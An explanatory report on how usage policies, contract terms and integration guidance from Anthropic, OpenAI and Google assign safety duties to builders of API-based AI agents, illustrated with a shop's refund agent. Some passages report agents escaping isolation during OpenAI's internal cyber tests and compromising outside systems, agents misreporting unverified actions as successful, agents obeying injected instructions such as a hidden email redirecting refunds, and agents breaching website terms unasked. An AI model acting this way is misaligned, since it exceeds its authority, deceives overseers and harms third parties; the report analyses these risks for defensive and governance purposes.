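# Usage policies and integration guidance for AI agents built by API customers

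## Agents built on a rented model, and who controls which part

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. It may browse the web, run code, send messages or spend money. Most businesses that run agents rent a model rather than train their own. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train large models and sell access to them through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which a customer's software sends text or images to the model and receives its output. The company that makes and serves the model is the provider. An agent that a customer designs and runs on a rented model is an API-built agent, and that customer is the builder. A first-party agent is one that the provider designs, runs and sells itself.

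The builder and the model provider each control only part of an API-built agent. The builder cannot retrain the model, and the provider cannot control the bank account from which the agent spends. Providers try to address this with a usage policy (rules on what customers may do with the models), contract terms, and integration guidance, which is documentation on how to connect a model to tools safely. Much of that guidance consists of delegated duties, which are safety tasks the provider assigns to the builder, such as running the agent on an isolated machine or having a person approve payments. An engineered safeguard, by contrast, works through training or software and protects people even if the builder ignores the documentation.

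An online shop might automate its refunds with an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and pays money back. The shop is the builder. Its programmers have written the harness, which is the software that surrounds the model, runs the agent, holds the passwords and executes the model's proposed actions.

### The agent loop

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for her $45 back.

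1. The harness sends a request to the provider's API. The request contains the shop's standing instructions, a list of tools with the parameters each one takes, and the text of the email.
2. The model, running on the provider's servers, returns a tool call. This is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the values to run it with, here the order lookup and the order number from the email. Nothing has happened yet in the shop's systems.
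3. The harness reads the call, decides whether to allow it, and runs it against the order database with the shop's own password.
4. The harness sends the result back to the API, and the model produces its next output on the basis of everything so far. This time it is a call to the refund tool, for $45.
5. The harness checks and executes that call too, returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary message with no tool call in it, such as a reply to the customer.

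Agents that operate a whole computer use the same cycle. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documents a feature whose current version dates from August 2026. The feature's tools are 17 basic operations, such as taking a screenshot, clicking and typing, and Anthropic tells builders that "your application runs every call in an environment you control." OpenAI's guide to computer use describes an equivalent loop, in which a proposed action arrives with the status "completed". That status means only that the model has finished writing the proposal, and the builder's application still has to carry out the action.

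One model response can contain several calls, such as one to fill in a form and another to press the submit button. Anthropic instructs builders to run such a batch in order and stop at the first failure, because later actions usually depend on earlier ones. If a person has to confirm consequential actions, the harness must ask before each call rather than once per response, because a batch can finish a multistep action in a single turn. The loop also needs a length limit, which is set in the builder's code. Anthropic's sample program stops after ten rounds by default and OpenAI's after twenty responses, but a builder who copies either one can raise or remove the limit.

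### Dividing control

In an agent's loop, the provider usually controls what happens on its servers, and the builder controls what happens between requests.

| Part | Who controls it | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Provider | How readily the model obeys a command inside an email |
| Checks on the provider's servers | Provider, though the builder can influence some of them | Software that scans requests and outputs for signs of abuse |
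| Customer account | Provider | The power to restrict or close the shop's access |
| Instructions and tool list | Builder | The refund rules, and whether a refund tool exists at all |
| Harness | Builder | The code that turns a proposed refund into a payment |
| Credentials | Builder | The keys to the order database and the payment service |
| Execution environment | Builder | The machine on which the code runs, and the networks it can reach |
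| Approval screen | Builder | The page on which an employee accepts or rejects a refund |

The builder makes the final decision on every action. OpenAI writes in its guide, "Your application owns the session, permissions, and cleanup." The provider can withdraw the model altogether, but it cannot stop a particular payment once the harness has received the call.

The provider can see the email, the order record and the proposed refund because they pass through its API. But it cannot tell from a request whether an employee looked at the approval screen, or whether the agent runs in a sandbox, meaning an isolated machine, container or browser profile that limits what it can reach and damage. For example, when a builder switches on computer use, Anthropic's API automatically adds a passage to the model's instructions stating that it has access to "a sandboxed computing environment." Whether that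 is true depends entirely on the builder. The model would receive the same sentence if the harness were controlling an employee's everyday laptop with the employee's email open.

The row for server checks is harder to assign to one party than the others, because the provider runs the checks but the builder has some control over them. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are models trained to flag one type of content, over whatever its computer use tools return. If a screenshot seems to contain a planted instruction, the classifiers steer the model to check with the user that the instruction came from them before acting on it. Builders can ask support to switch this off. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with no human in the loop, which would have nobody to ask. This means the builders with the strongest reason to remove the check are those whose agents run unsupervised. Anthropic describes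 the scan for its computer use tools, so a refund agent that fetches email through the shop's own functions falls outside that description. OpenAI also splits control. Its API can attach a pending safety check to a proposed action. OpenAI's sample program stops when this happens, but each builder's code determines how its own agent responds.

A company other than the builder can also control the execution environment. OpenAI offers builders a browser that it hosts, and firms such as Browserbase and E2B rent out browsers and desktops for agents to operate. If the shop rents from one of these firms, that third company runs the machine and applies its own data policy, while the shop remains responsible for what the agent may do there.

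In a first-party agent, one company controls nearly every row of the table. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "dots", always-on agents that each have their own computer. Users choose which apps to connect and set rules for what a dot may do on its own. OpenAI supplies the protected workspace, the sign-in system and a separate check before the dot acts. If OpenAI decides that dots need another confirmation step, where the agent pauses until a person approves an action, its engineers can build one for every user. For the shop's refund agent, OpenAI can recommend the same step or require it in the terms of service, but it must rely on the shop to write the code.

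The provider's safeguards can cover both sorts of agent. Anthropic's online policy history (2026) shows that the company was already planning in October 2024 to use one standard set of safeguards for general access through its chat product, Claude.ai, and through its API. The plan combined access controls, real-time filters on prompts and outputs, slower monitoring after the fact, and a procedure for detecting and patching jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions. All of these act on the text going in and out of the model, and none limits the size of a refund an agent can issue.

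### Three sources of harm

The division of control matters because harm can start in different places, and the party best placed to prevent it changes accordingly.

A malicious builder might set up the shop as a fraud, with a "refund agent" designed to trick worried customers into revealing their card details. Integration guidance is useless here, since a builder who intends harm won't add an approval screen to prevent it. Only the provider's controls remain: a model trained to refuse, checks on the servers, and the power to close the account.

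Far more often, the builder is honest and the agent makes a mistake. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick the wrong tool, click in the wrong place or take unexpected actions to solve a problem, and that it "sometimes acts as if its actions succeeded without explicitly checking their results." An agent could also treat a successful action as a failure. For example, the payment service sends the $45, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the harness reports an error and the model proposes the refund again. A better model might check the order first. A few lines in the harness that refuse a second refund on the same order would prevent the loss with any model, and only the shop can write them.

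An agent can cause serious harm without a malicious operator or an outside attacker, even when a provider controls every part of the system. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's own models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, so the case is a poor guide to how a released model behaves in a shop.

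The third source is an outsider who manipulates the agent, usually by prompt injection, which is text in a web page, file or message that causes a model to follow the outsider's instructions. Agents are vulnerable because the loop puts the shop's refund rules and a stranger's email into one stretch of input, with no hard barrier between them. In Anthropic's format, the harness returns tool results in a message labeled "user", the same label that the instructions of the person in charge carry. A further tag identifies the tool results, and the model is trained to treat them differently. But Anthropic concedes that Claude sometimes obeys commands it finds in a web page or an image, even when they conflict with the builder's instructions.

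An attack on the shop might be an email containing a notice, in white type on a white background, that refunds now go to a new card number. The provider can train the model to ignore such text and can scan for it. The builder can limit the damage if the agent follows the text anyway, for example by making the refund tool pay only the card used for the purchase. OpenAI advises builders to treat everything on the screen as untrusted, and to apply that rule in their own software as well as in the model's instructions.

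Not every deceitful email is an injection. A customer who falsely claims that her kettle broke is committing ordinary fraud, which might fool a human clerk too. But a lie can also be an attempt to steer the agent, as in "Your manager already approved this refund." A refund to the wrong person involves the same valid tool call and password whether the shop is crooked, its agent made a mistake or a stranger planted the instruction. A provider that notices a run of strange refunds therefore has to look beyond the calls to tell an offender from a victim.

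### Earlier divisions of duty, and the safety frameworks

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 white paper by Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal, Miles Brundage and colleagues at OpenAI, made a similar division among three parties before agents were in wide use. The model developer trains the model, which broadly determines what it can do and how it behaves. The system deployer builds and operates the larger system around the model, which includes writing the standing instructions, routing the model's calls to tools and giving people an interface. The user starts the agent and sets its goal. One organization can fill several of these roles. The shop is the deployer, and it is also the user if its own staff set the agent to work. The customer with the cracked kettle is a third party with whom the agent deals.

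Shavit and colleagues wanted at least one human party to be answerable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. They proposed seven practices toward that end:

- testing whether an agent suits its task
- restricting its actions and requiring approval for some of them
- setting cautious default behavior
- keeping its activity legible to people
- monitoring it automatically
- making it traceable to someone responsible
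- preserving the ability to shut it down

Most of these practices reappear in today's integration guidance, but the paper offered them as building blocks and listed unsolved questions for each. According to the paper, the field would have to answer those questions before anyone could turn the practices into fixed rules.

In its more recent policy paper, OpenAI asks governments to require each of four parties to secure the systems it controls. The newly added party is the inference provider, which hosts and runs models. The distinction matters to a builder because the shop could rent Claude directly from Anthropic or through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry. On those two platforms, Anthropic offers only earlier test versions of computer use.

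The providers' frontier safety frameworks, which set out how each company tests and contains its most capable models, address severe risks rather than the everyday conduct of customers' agents. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, covers catastrophic risks and refers to the company's Usage Policy for other concerns. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of April 15, 2025, tracks three areas of capability that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI was still applying it on September 1, 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was already preparing a new version. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published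 on April 17, 2026, comes closest to covering customers' agents. When its evaluators test a model, they try to add software and computing power to assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model" as well. This takes account of what customers might build but places no duty on them, and the safeguards that Google DeepMind lists, including monitoring, account moderation and user verification, are all applied by the provider. A refund agent that pays the wrong people falls far below the thresholds in these frameworks, so the shop has to look for its obligations in the usage policy and the contract.

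## What usage policies demand of agent builders

In early 2024 a usage policy was mostly a list of content that people must not ask a model to produce and fields in which they must not use it. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) read the policies of 30 organizations line by line and found 127 distinct prohibited uses. Anthropic's policy listed 69 of them and OpenAI's listed 46, while the policies of some small startups listed about 15. Disinformation and harassment appeared in 26 policies each, medical advice in eight and weapons in seven.

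Klyman distinguishes a usage policy, which governs the user, from a model behavior policy, which governs what the model will do. The two are fairly easy to separate for a chatbot, because the user asks and the model answers. An agent's user sets only a goal and the model picks the steps, so the provider has to decide whether a bad step counts as the user's conduct or the model's.

Usage policies still consist largely of bans, but providers have since added agentic-use provisions, which are clauses written specifically for agents. Builders now face four kinds of clauses: bans on certain purposes, assignments of responsibility for the agent's acts, required procedures such as human review, and duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on November 12, 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) on November 20. Google divides its rules between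 its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on December 17, 2024, and its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), effective March 23, 2026.

### Banned purposes

Anthropic's bans apply to everyone who sends input to Claude, including a business that uses the model through a cloud platform and the customers who use that business's agent. The bans cover breaking into computer systems, fraud, spam, fake reviews, tracking people without their consent, and many other uses. OpenAI and Google ban most of the same things in fewer words.

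Anthropic's help article *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of banned agent uses under four headings: surveillance, harmful content, abuse at scale and unauthorized access to systems. Builders may not use an agent to flood a crisis helpline, mass-report accounts on a social network, or enter another person's account with stored credentials they have no permission to use. Nearly every example describes deliberate misuse. The article gives no advice on how large a payment an agent may make without human review, or what kind of machine the agent should run on. When Anthropic announced the article in its *Usage policy update* (2025), it called the examples supplementary guidance that did not replace the policy.

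Deliberate misuse also led to the newest bans. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company combined its rules on such campaigns into one section, which also prohibits building or selling tools for them. A builder who sells an agent that writes fake reviews therefore breaks the policy even if only the buyers post them.

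Some bans protect the provider's business, as Klyman noted in 2024. They matter to builders because a working agent produces valuable records. The shop, for example, might save thousands of its agent's tool calls and use them to train a cheaper model to take over refunds from the agent. OpenAI forbids using its models' output to train a substitute for them, even if the customer first collected that output through ordinary product use, though a customer's contract may allow exceptions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires prior authorization to train any AI model on Claude's outputs.

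Klyman warned that differences between policies could fragment the market. Builders whose harnesses can switch between models will encounter these differences, and switching to save money may move an agent to a provider that prohibits its entire use case. OpenAI bans real-money gambling, which Anthropic's policy does not mention. Google does not let builders use the Gemini API in apps that people under 18 are likely to use, while Anthropic permits products for minors if builders follow extra guidelines.

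### Responsibility for the agent's acts

Until November 2026, Anthropic's policy contained little about agents specifically. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, preserves the earlier clause: "Agentic use cases must still comply with the Usage Policy," followed by a link to the help article. The clause did not specify who was responsible for a step that the model chose by itself.

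Anthropic now makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply with its usage policy, "including actions those agents take through tools, browsers, or connected systems." This provision has no exception for builders who did not intend or could not have foreseen an action, and it prescribes no precautions. Two builders whose agents breach the policy in the same way are equally responsible under it, even if one isolated its agent and the other let it run on the owner's laptop.

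Google's clause goes further by making builders who use its "agentic services, including the Computer Use API" "solely responsible for the actions and tasks performed by the service." Google says this involves judging whether the service suits the task, authorizing its access to data and systems, and supervising it in production. It delegates these duties to builders but sets no standard for how well they must perform them. The terms also don't define "agentic services." The clause plainly covers a builder who uses computer control, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose refund agent calls the shop's own functions through the ordinary Gemini API.

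The clause is fairly new. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, effective May 14, 2024, had no section on agents. That version advised builders to lower the model's safety settings only "if necessary and appropriate". Google has since replaced that advice with a statement that builders are responsible for determining the right settings.

OpenAI's usage policy has no comparable sentence about agents. It holds people accountable in general terms for inappropriate use, and addresses agents mainly by requiring human review of certain actions. How these clauses affect liability depends on the surrounding contract.

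### Required review and control

Besides banning some uses, a usage policy can require builders to follow set procedures for permitted ones. OpenAI used to vet permitted uses itself. According to its changelog, in late October 2022 it stopped making builders wait for approval of their applications, and about two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register those applications. It turned to monitoring instead, so builders had to judge for themselves whether a planned application complied.

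The OpenAI rule that matters most for agents bans "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review." OpenAI's list of sensitive areas is open-ended and names twelve, including housing, employment, insurance, medicine, and financial activities and credit. An action is high-stakes if it would "materially affect a person's rights, safety, access to essential services" or similar interests, whether it is a decision, a transaction, a submission or any other step.

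In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, the same rule covered "high-stakes decisions". The one-word change matters for agents that act without making the final decision, such as one that fills in and files an application for disability benefits. An official decides the claim later, but a wrong entry could cost the applicant months of income. Under the old wording, the builder could argue that there was no decision to review. Under the new wording, the filing itself is a high-stakes action. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* has a similar rule for the company's own product. It forbids ChatGPT agent users from making automated decisions in sensitive domains without human involvement.

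OpenAI also rewrote its rule on professional advice. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, quotes the 2025 text, which banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. The 2026 text applies to "building or offering AI tools" that give others such advice. The duty therefore falls on the company that offers a legal-advice agent rather than on the tenant who asks it about a lease.

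Anthropic describes its procedures in much more detail. Its high-risk requirements date from the *Usage Policy* (2024) that took effect on June 6, 2024. The company explained in *Updating our Usage Policy* that some decisions have serious consequences for individuals and require specialized expertise. The requirements first covered law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and automatically published journalism. A "qualified professional in that field" had to review advice or a decision before it reached a consumer or became final, and the business had to disclose its use of AI.

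The list's boundaries were vague because it covered any integration "related to" things like legal interpretation. Anthropic's September 2025 version narrowed the requirements to consumer-facing outputs and exempted dealings between businesses. This created another difficulty, because an agent that one business sells to another can still make decisions about people. For example, a software firm might sell a warehouse operator an agent that sets workers' shifts.

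Since November 2026, the test for whether the requirements apply has been the effect on an individual. They cover anyone who uses Claude to make what Anthropic calls a "High-risk AI Recommendation" in one of eleven areas. The list includes setting someone's shifts or pay, adjusting a dose of medicine, fixing a credit limit, ranking rental applicants and grading an admissions exam. Journalism is no longer on the list, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* on the day the policy took effect. An agent that publishes news articles without an editor no longer needs human review under these rules, though the ban on disinformation still applies.

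A qualified person must "meaningfully review" each recommendation before anyone relies on it, and must have the authority to change it. A person is qualified if they have the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a license where the law requires one. This definition is looser than the 2024 requirement for a professional, but the new requirements for the review are stricter.

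Several kinds of work fall outside the requirements:

- general information that the agent does not apply to one person's circumstances
- internal drafts and research, as long as they are not the recommendation that is finally delivered
- carrying out a decision that a person has already made
- applying a fixed rule or formula where the model exercises no judgment about the individual

Builders can use the last two exclusions to design agents that stay out of the high-risk category. If a landlord has decided to end a tenancy and tells an agent to send the notice, Anthropic does not require a second review, but OpenAI's rule counts sending the notice as a separate action. The landlord's decision might serve as the human review, but OpenAI does not specify whether a review must come after the agent prepares the document.

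Anthropic has new, separate rules for hardware that acts on Claude's output without human approval and could hurt people, for example by driving among them, crushing a hand, releasing a chemical or administering a drug. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. Limits on speed, force, temperature and the like must come from "the equipment or a controller independent of model output." The rules exempt household devices that stay within their manufacturer's safety limits and can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience. They also exempt plans and commands that a qualified person checks before a machine executes them.

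Google tends to prohibit uses in dangerous fields where Anthropic allows them with conditions. Google does not allow builders to use the Gemini API in clinical practice or to provide medical advice, and its robotics terms exclude safety-critical work such as healthcare and transportation. In other high-risk fields, Google prohibits automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights unless a human supervises them. The agentic section of the API terms adds a rule about the harness: "You will not automatically bypass any requests for human confirmation." A builder may not write code that approves every such request, but the rule does not require the builder to create any.

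### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Anthropic requires every consumer-facing chatbot or agent that communicates directly with external users to disclose that it is an AI. The 2024 version of its usage policy already applied this rule to agents. The notice must appear, at a minimum, at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface, and it need not mention Claude.

That minimum suits a chat window better than an agent that works elsewhere. The refund agent answers by email, where there is no session and perhaps no interface, so the sensible reading is that each message should carry a notice. The minimum is harder to apply when an agent phones a restaurant on its user's behalf, because the waiter who answers is outside the company but may not be a "user". A separate ban on convincing people that they are talking to a human would prohibit the agent from lying to the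 waiter, but would not clearly require it to disclose that it is an AI without being asked.

In high-risk areas, the duty to disclose AI use applies to decisions as well as conversations. A rejected job applicant must be told that AI was used to produce the recommendation, even if a recruiter reviewed it and signed the letter.

OpenAI's and Google's policies prohibit deception but impose no general duty to disclose that an agent is an AI. OpenAI bans deceit, impersonation, and implying that an AI holds professional credentials. Google bans claiming that a human alone created some content "in order to deceive". If the refund agent signs its emails "Emma, customer service" and assures a customer that Emma is a real employee, it probably breaks all three policies. If it signs them "Customer service" and says nothing else about who wrote them, it clearly breaches only Anthropic's policy. Laws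 may still require disclosure.

### Four hard cases

The providers' review rules look alike until one applies them to particular cases.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a human | Advice or a decision about an individual in eleven listed areas | Any step with a material effect on a person, in twelve listed areas or similar ones | An automated decision that materially harms someone's rights in a high-risk field |
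| What the human must do | Review it meaningfully, with relevant expertise and the power to change it | Review it | Supervise |
| Decisions in the person's favor | Four kinds exempt from review | No exemption | Outside the rule |

**The agent refuses a valid refund.** The customer's kettle arrived cracked, but the agent misreads the delivery date and tells her that the return period has ended. An ordinary refund is not in any of Anthropic's eleven areas, so Anthropic doesn't require anyone to review the refusal. OpenAI's rule could apply because a refund is a financial transaction, but $45 is unlikely to count as a material effect. It is similarly doubtful that Google's rule applies. The best argument against the shop is based on consumer law. If the law entitles her to the money, the refusal may be illegal, and Anthropic makes the shop responsible for ensuring that its agent's actions comply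 with a policy that bans illegal activity. This helps her only if somebody notices the refusal after it happens.

The result would change if she had bought accident insurance for the kettle. Anthropic's list includes decisions on insurance claims of any amount, so a qualified person would have to review the refusal of the same $45. Anthropic's rule depends on the type of decision, while OpenAI's depends more on the stakes. A rule based on type is easier for a builder to program, since the harness can send every insurance refusal to an employee. Judging materiality takes more thought, but it can catch a harmful action that nobody put on a list.

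**The agent approves a claim.** Suppose a home insurer's agent approves $40,000 for a burst pipe. Where the law permits, Anthropic waives human review for paying an insurance claim if the outcome is wholly favorable to the individual. The waiver also covers approving care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare program, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A reduced payment does not qualify, so the insurer needs a reviewer if its agent offers $30,000. Approving a loan does not qualify either, because it leaves the borrower in debt. OpenAI has no such exemption, and $40,000 has a material effect on the homeowner, so on a natural reading a person must review the approval, and an insurer that moved its agent from Claude to an OpenAI model would have to add that review.

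Anthropic's waiver of human review for approvals makes sense given its purpose of protecting the person the decision concerns, since few claimants are harmed by prompt payment. But someone who plants instructions in a claim form also wants an approval, and the waiver means no human has to review it. The insurer can still have someone review approvals to protect its own money, though the policy doesn't require it.

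**The agent breaks a website's terms without being told to.** The refund agent opens a courier's website to check when a parcel arrived, but the site's terms forbid automated visitors. Nobody at the shop asked for this or knew about the terms. Anthropic bans actions that "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services," and the shop is responsible for what its agent does in a browser. As written, the ban makes no exception for a shop that didn't know the terms. The shop could still argue that visiting a page in breach of its terms is different from circumventing them. That argument would be much weaker if the agent had solved a CAPTCHA to get in.

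OpenAI and Google ban compromising or abusing other people's systems, but their usage policies contain no general rule about other websites' terms. A single visit to a tracking page would probably not breach either policy, but Google's API terms would make the shop solely responsible for the visit if the agent was using computer control.

If an agent drafts decisions on rental applications and a clerk has approved the last 900 without a change, the clerk may still be reviewing them properly, because the drafts might all have been right. Anthropic's policy requires that the clerk understand tenant selection, really examine each case and have the authority to overrule the draft. Otherwise the landlord is in breach, and the exclusion for internal drafting doesn't apply, because the draft is in substance the decision the applicant receives. But Anthropic sets no minimum time per case and does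 not require records of how often reviewers disagree. OpenAI requires only "human review", which the clerk's click might satisfy. A manager who watches the system as a whole and never opens an individual file might satisfy Google's requirement of "human supervision". Even Anthropic's stricter wording would be hard for it to apply, because it sees the drafts but not how the clerk reviews them.

### Careless design by an honest builder

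The bans work best against a malicious builder. Someone who builds a "refund agent" to collect card numbers violates all three policies from the start, and the provider can close the account without waiting for a victim. But the provider has to find the offender first, and Klyman concluded that providers struggle to enforce these policies and seldom reveal how they do it.

The policies can do little about outsiders who manipulate an agent. Anthropic bans prompt injection aimed at its models' safeguards, but a stranger who hides instructions in an email to the shop may have no account to close. If the planted text makes the agent send phishing messages to other customers, the shop's agent has broken the policy, and the responsibility clause holds the shop responsible, with no exception for having been attacked. Anthropic's policy mentions injection as a risk for builders to assess only in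 the part on physical actions.

The three usage policies cover an honest builder's careless design only when the resulting accident happens to match a ban. Suppose the shop gives its agent access to every customer's records and an unlimited refund tool, with no approval screen. None of the policies clearly prohibits this setup. If the agent emails one customer's address and medical complaint to another, the email may break privacy law and therefore violate the policy. If the agent pays the same refund ten times, the shop loses $450 and has probably violated nothing.

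Making builders answer for results lets each one choose its own precautions. This is useful because an online shop, a hospital and a bank need different safeguards, and a provider that knows little about their systems could easily write a rule that fits none of them. But a small shop may not know which precautions exist, and a rule that applies after a breach gives it little guidance while it is writing the code. Google's requirements that builders supervise the agent and authorize its access apply closer to the design stage, but a builder could still not know from them whether an unlimited refund tool is acceptable.

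Anthropic's rules for physical actions show that a usage policy can regulate design directly. If the shop let Claude run a robot arm that packs kettles beside its workers, the arm would need a speed limit the model cannot override and a person able to stop it. These duties apply before anyone is hurt, regardless of the builder's intentions. No provider's usage policy requires the equivalent for money, which would be a maximum refund fixed in the harness, where the model cannot change it.

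## When terms and documentation are legally binding

Precautions such as a limit on refunds belong in integration guidance. Whether a builder must follow that guidance depends on its contract with the provider and how firmly the provider worded the guidance.

A contractual duty is a promise, and a builder who breaks it is in breach even if nobody is harmed. The provider may then be able to end the contract or claim compensation for its own losses. A condition of access is a requirement for getting or keeping the service, so a builder who doesn't meet it can't use the service. A builder can choose whether to follow advice.

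Terms can also make a benefit conditional. A provider may promise to defend a builder in certain lawsuits, but only if the builder used the provider's safety features. A builder that leaves those features off breaks no promise, but has to pay for its own defense.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, 2026, require API customers to use the APIs only "in accordance with the applicable documentation" and to ensure that their own users do the same. The table lists this broad contractual duty alongside other provisions that agent builders encounter.

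| Provision | Kind | If the builder ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Google forbids Gemini API customers to bypass requests for human confirmation automatically | Contractual duty | Breach, whether or not anyone comes to harm |
| OpenAI requires API use to follow the documentation | Contractual duty whose content sits in another document | Breach, if the documentation makes the step compulsory |
| Anthropic's API rejects a request that leaves one of the model's tool calls unanswered | Condition of access | The request fails |
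| OpenAI defends customers against some infringement claims, but not if they left relevant safety features unused | Condition of a benefit | The builder pays for its own defense |
| Anthropic suggests that builders "consider taking precautions" | Advice | No breach on that ground alone |

### When the contract points to a guide that only recommends

OpenAI's contract makes a second document binding by referring to it, a technique lawyers call incorporation by reference. This spares the provider from copying technical rules into the contract. Anything the guide says builders "must" do becomes a contractual requirement, but its recommendations do not.

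A builder who ignores a step that the guide calls mandatory is probably in breach, but skipping a step it only recommends, such as using a sandbox, probably isn't a breach. OpenAI could argue that a customer who skips a recommended step is not using the API "in accordance with" the documentation. But that reading would turn every tip into an obligation, including tips on writing better prompts, and it is hard to believe that either side intended this. Courts also tend to resolve real ambiguity against the party that drafted the contract.

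The general API terms that every Gemini API customer must accept use narrower wording (Google, 2021). They make "terms within the accompanying API documentation" part of the contract, which suggests that a guide can contain both binding terms and ordinary explanation. For example, an instruction to ask the user before acting looks like a term, but a tip about taking screenshots does not. Google's list of changes dates this clarification to late 2014, long before anyone built agents on its models.

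Google requires Gemini API customers whose applications use Google Maps data to comply with all of the documentation for that feature, but the section of its terms on agents contains no such requirement. A builder could therefore argue that Google did not mean to make its entire agent guide binding. Google could reply that its general terms already cover any binding instructions in the guide.

Anthropic's computer use guide contains both suggestions and commands. Anthropic suggests that builders "consider taking precautions such as" using an isolated machine with minimal privileges, withholding sensitive data such as logins, restricting access to a list of permitted websites, and having a human confirm consequential decisions. Even if a contract incorporated that sentence, it would at most oblige builders to consider these precautions. On the same page, Anthropic instructs builders to inform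 end users of the risks and obtain their consent before enabling computer use in a product.

Further down, Anthropic writes that computer use "requires a sandboxed computing environment." The sentence introduces a list of components, including a virtual display and a desktop, so it reads more naturally as a technical description than as a promise the builder would break by letting Claude control an employee's everyday laptop. It could bind the builder only if the contract made the guide binding, and publishing a guide doesn't do that by itself. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (January 2024) governed the use of any Anthropic API key. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state that they form part of the customer's agreement, and they prevail if the two conflict.

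A builder who skips a recommended sandbox probably does not breach Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms for that reason alone. But Anthropic's usage policy still makes the builder responsible for what the agent does. A provider's advice can also count against a builder in a lawsuit by someone else. If an injured shopper brings a negligence claim against the shop that built the agent, her lawyer can show that the provider had warned of the danger and recommended a precaution. The shop would then struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident.

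Another drawback for builders is that the provider can change incorporated documentation. OpenAI's clause links to a live website, and Google Cloud defines its documentation as including later updates. Under Google's general API terms, most changes to the terms take effect no sooner than 30 days after Google posts them. Changes that address new functions apply immediately, however, and many agent features are new functions. Anthropic's computer use guide is undated, so a builder who wants to prove its wording on a given day needs to have kept a copy.

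### The legal status of Google's confirmation rule

Google's computer use system can mark a proposed action as needing a person's approval. A clause in the Gemini API contract bars customers from bypassing these requests automatically, so a customer whose code does this breaches the contract even if every action was harmless. An employee who clicks "yes" each time without reading has probably not bypassed the requests automatically, since the clause doesn't say how carefully a person must look.

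The legal position is less clear for builders who use the same models through Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool*, an undated guide to a preview feature, says the terms of service do not allow builders to "bypass requests for human confirmation." That rule appears in the Gemini API terms, but Google states there that those terms do not govern direct use of its cloud services. The Service Specific Terms for cloud customers, last modified on July 16, 2026, contain no confirmation rule.

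The cloud terms instead make the customer solely responsible for an agent's actions, and for exercising judgment and supervision in production "to avoid any potential harm." Unless the rule appears elsewhere in a customer's agreement, the contract does not expressly state the ban that the guide describes. Google could argue that approving everything automatically is a failure of supervision, or that the guide's instruction is itself binding, but either argument would be weaker than an express clause.

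Google Cloud does impose firm oversight duties for some products. Customers of its anti-money-laundering service must ensure that trained compliance staff investigate and evaluate the system's output, and Google may suspend customers it merely suspects of failing to do so. The clause on agents contains no comparable instruction for a shop whose agent handles refunds.

### Terms for the providers' own agents

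OpenAI's most detailed oversight duties apply to users of dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI runs as a first-party product. Users are responsible for what their dots do and share on their behalf. They must provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences, including setting limits and reviewing actions and messages. If a dot makes purchases, the user must monitor the accounts involved and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider.

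The section on dots also covers "related agentic features", but that phrase probably doesn't include the refund agent. The API has its own section in the same document, and the section on dots concerns the access and authority that a user gives to an agent OpenAI supplies. A dot's user controls much less of the system than an API builder does, yet the user's contract describes the duty to oversee the agent more fully than the builder's section, which refers mainly to the documentation.

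Other agreements with similar names don't govern API-built agents either. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* apply to custom apps and connectors that plug into OpenAI's own products, and exclude its other services. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, effective October 8, 2025, cover products for individuals, such as Claude.ai.

### Indemnities and liability caps

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually from a lawsuit by an outsider. The indemnities providers give builders mostly concern intellectual property. OpenAI covers API customers against claims that using or distributing a model's output infringes someone's rights. It withdraws this cover if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features or restrictions.

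Another exclusion, which may matter more to agent builders, removes the cover if the customer used the output in combination with products or services that OpenAI did not provide. An API-built agent always does this, since the harness feeds the model's output into the builder's own software. Read literally, the exclusion would remove the cover from nearly every such agent, however careful its builder. A court might limit it to cases where the combination caused the infringement, but the clause does not include that limit. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older contract for API customers, had a similar exclusion that applied only to the extent that a claim arose from the combination.

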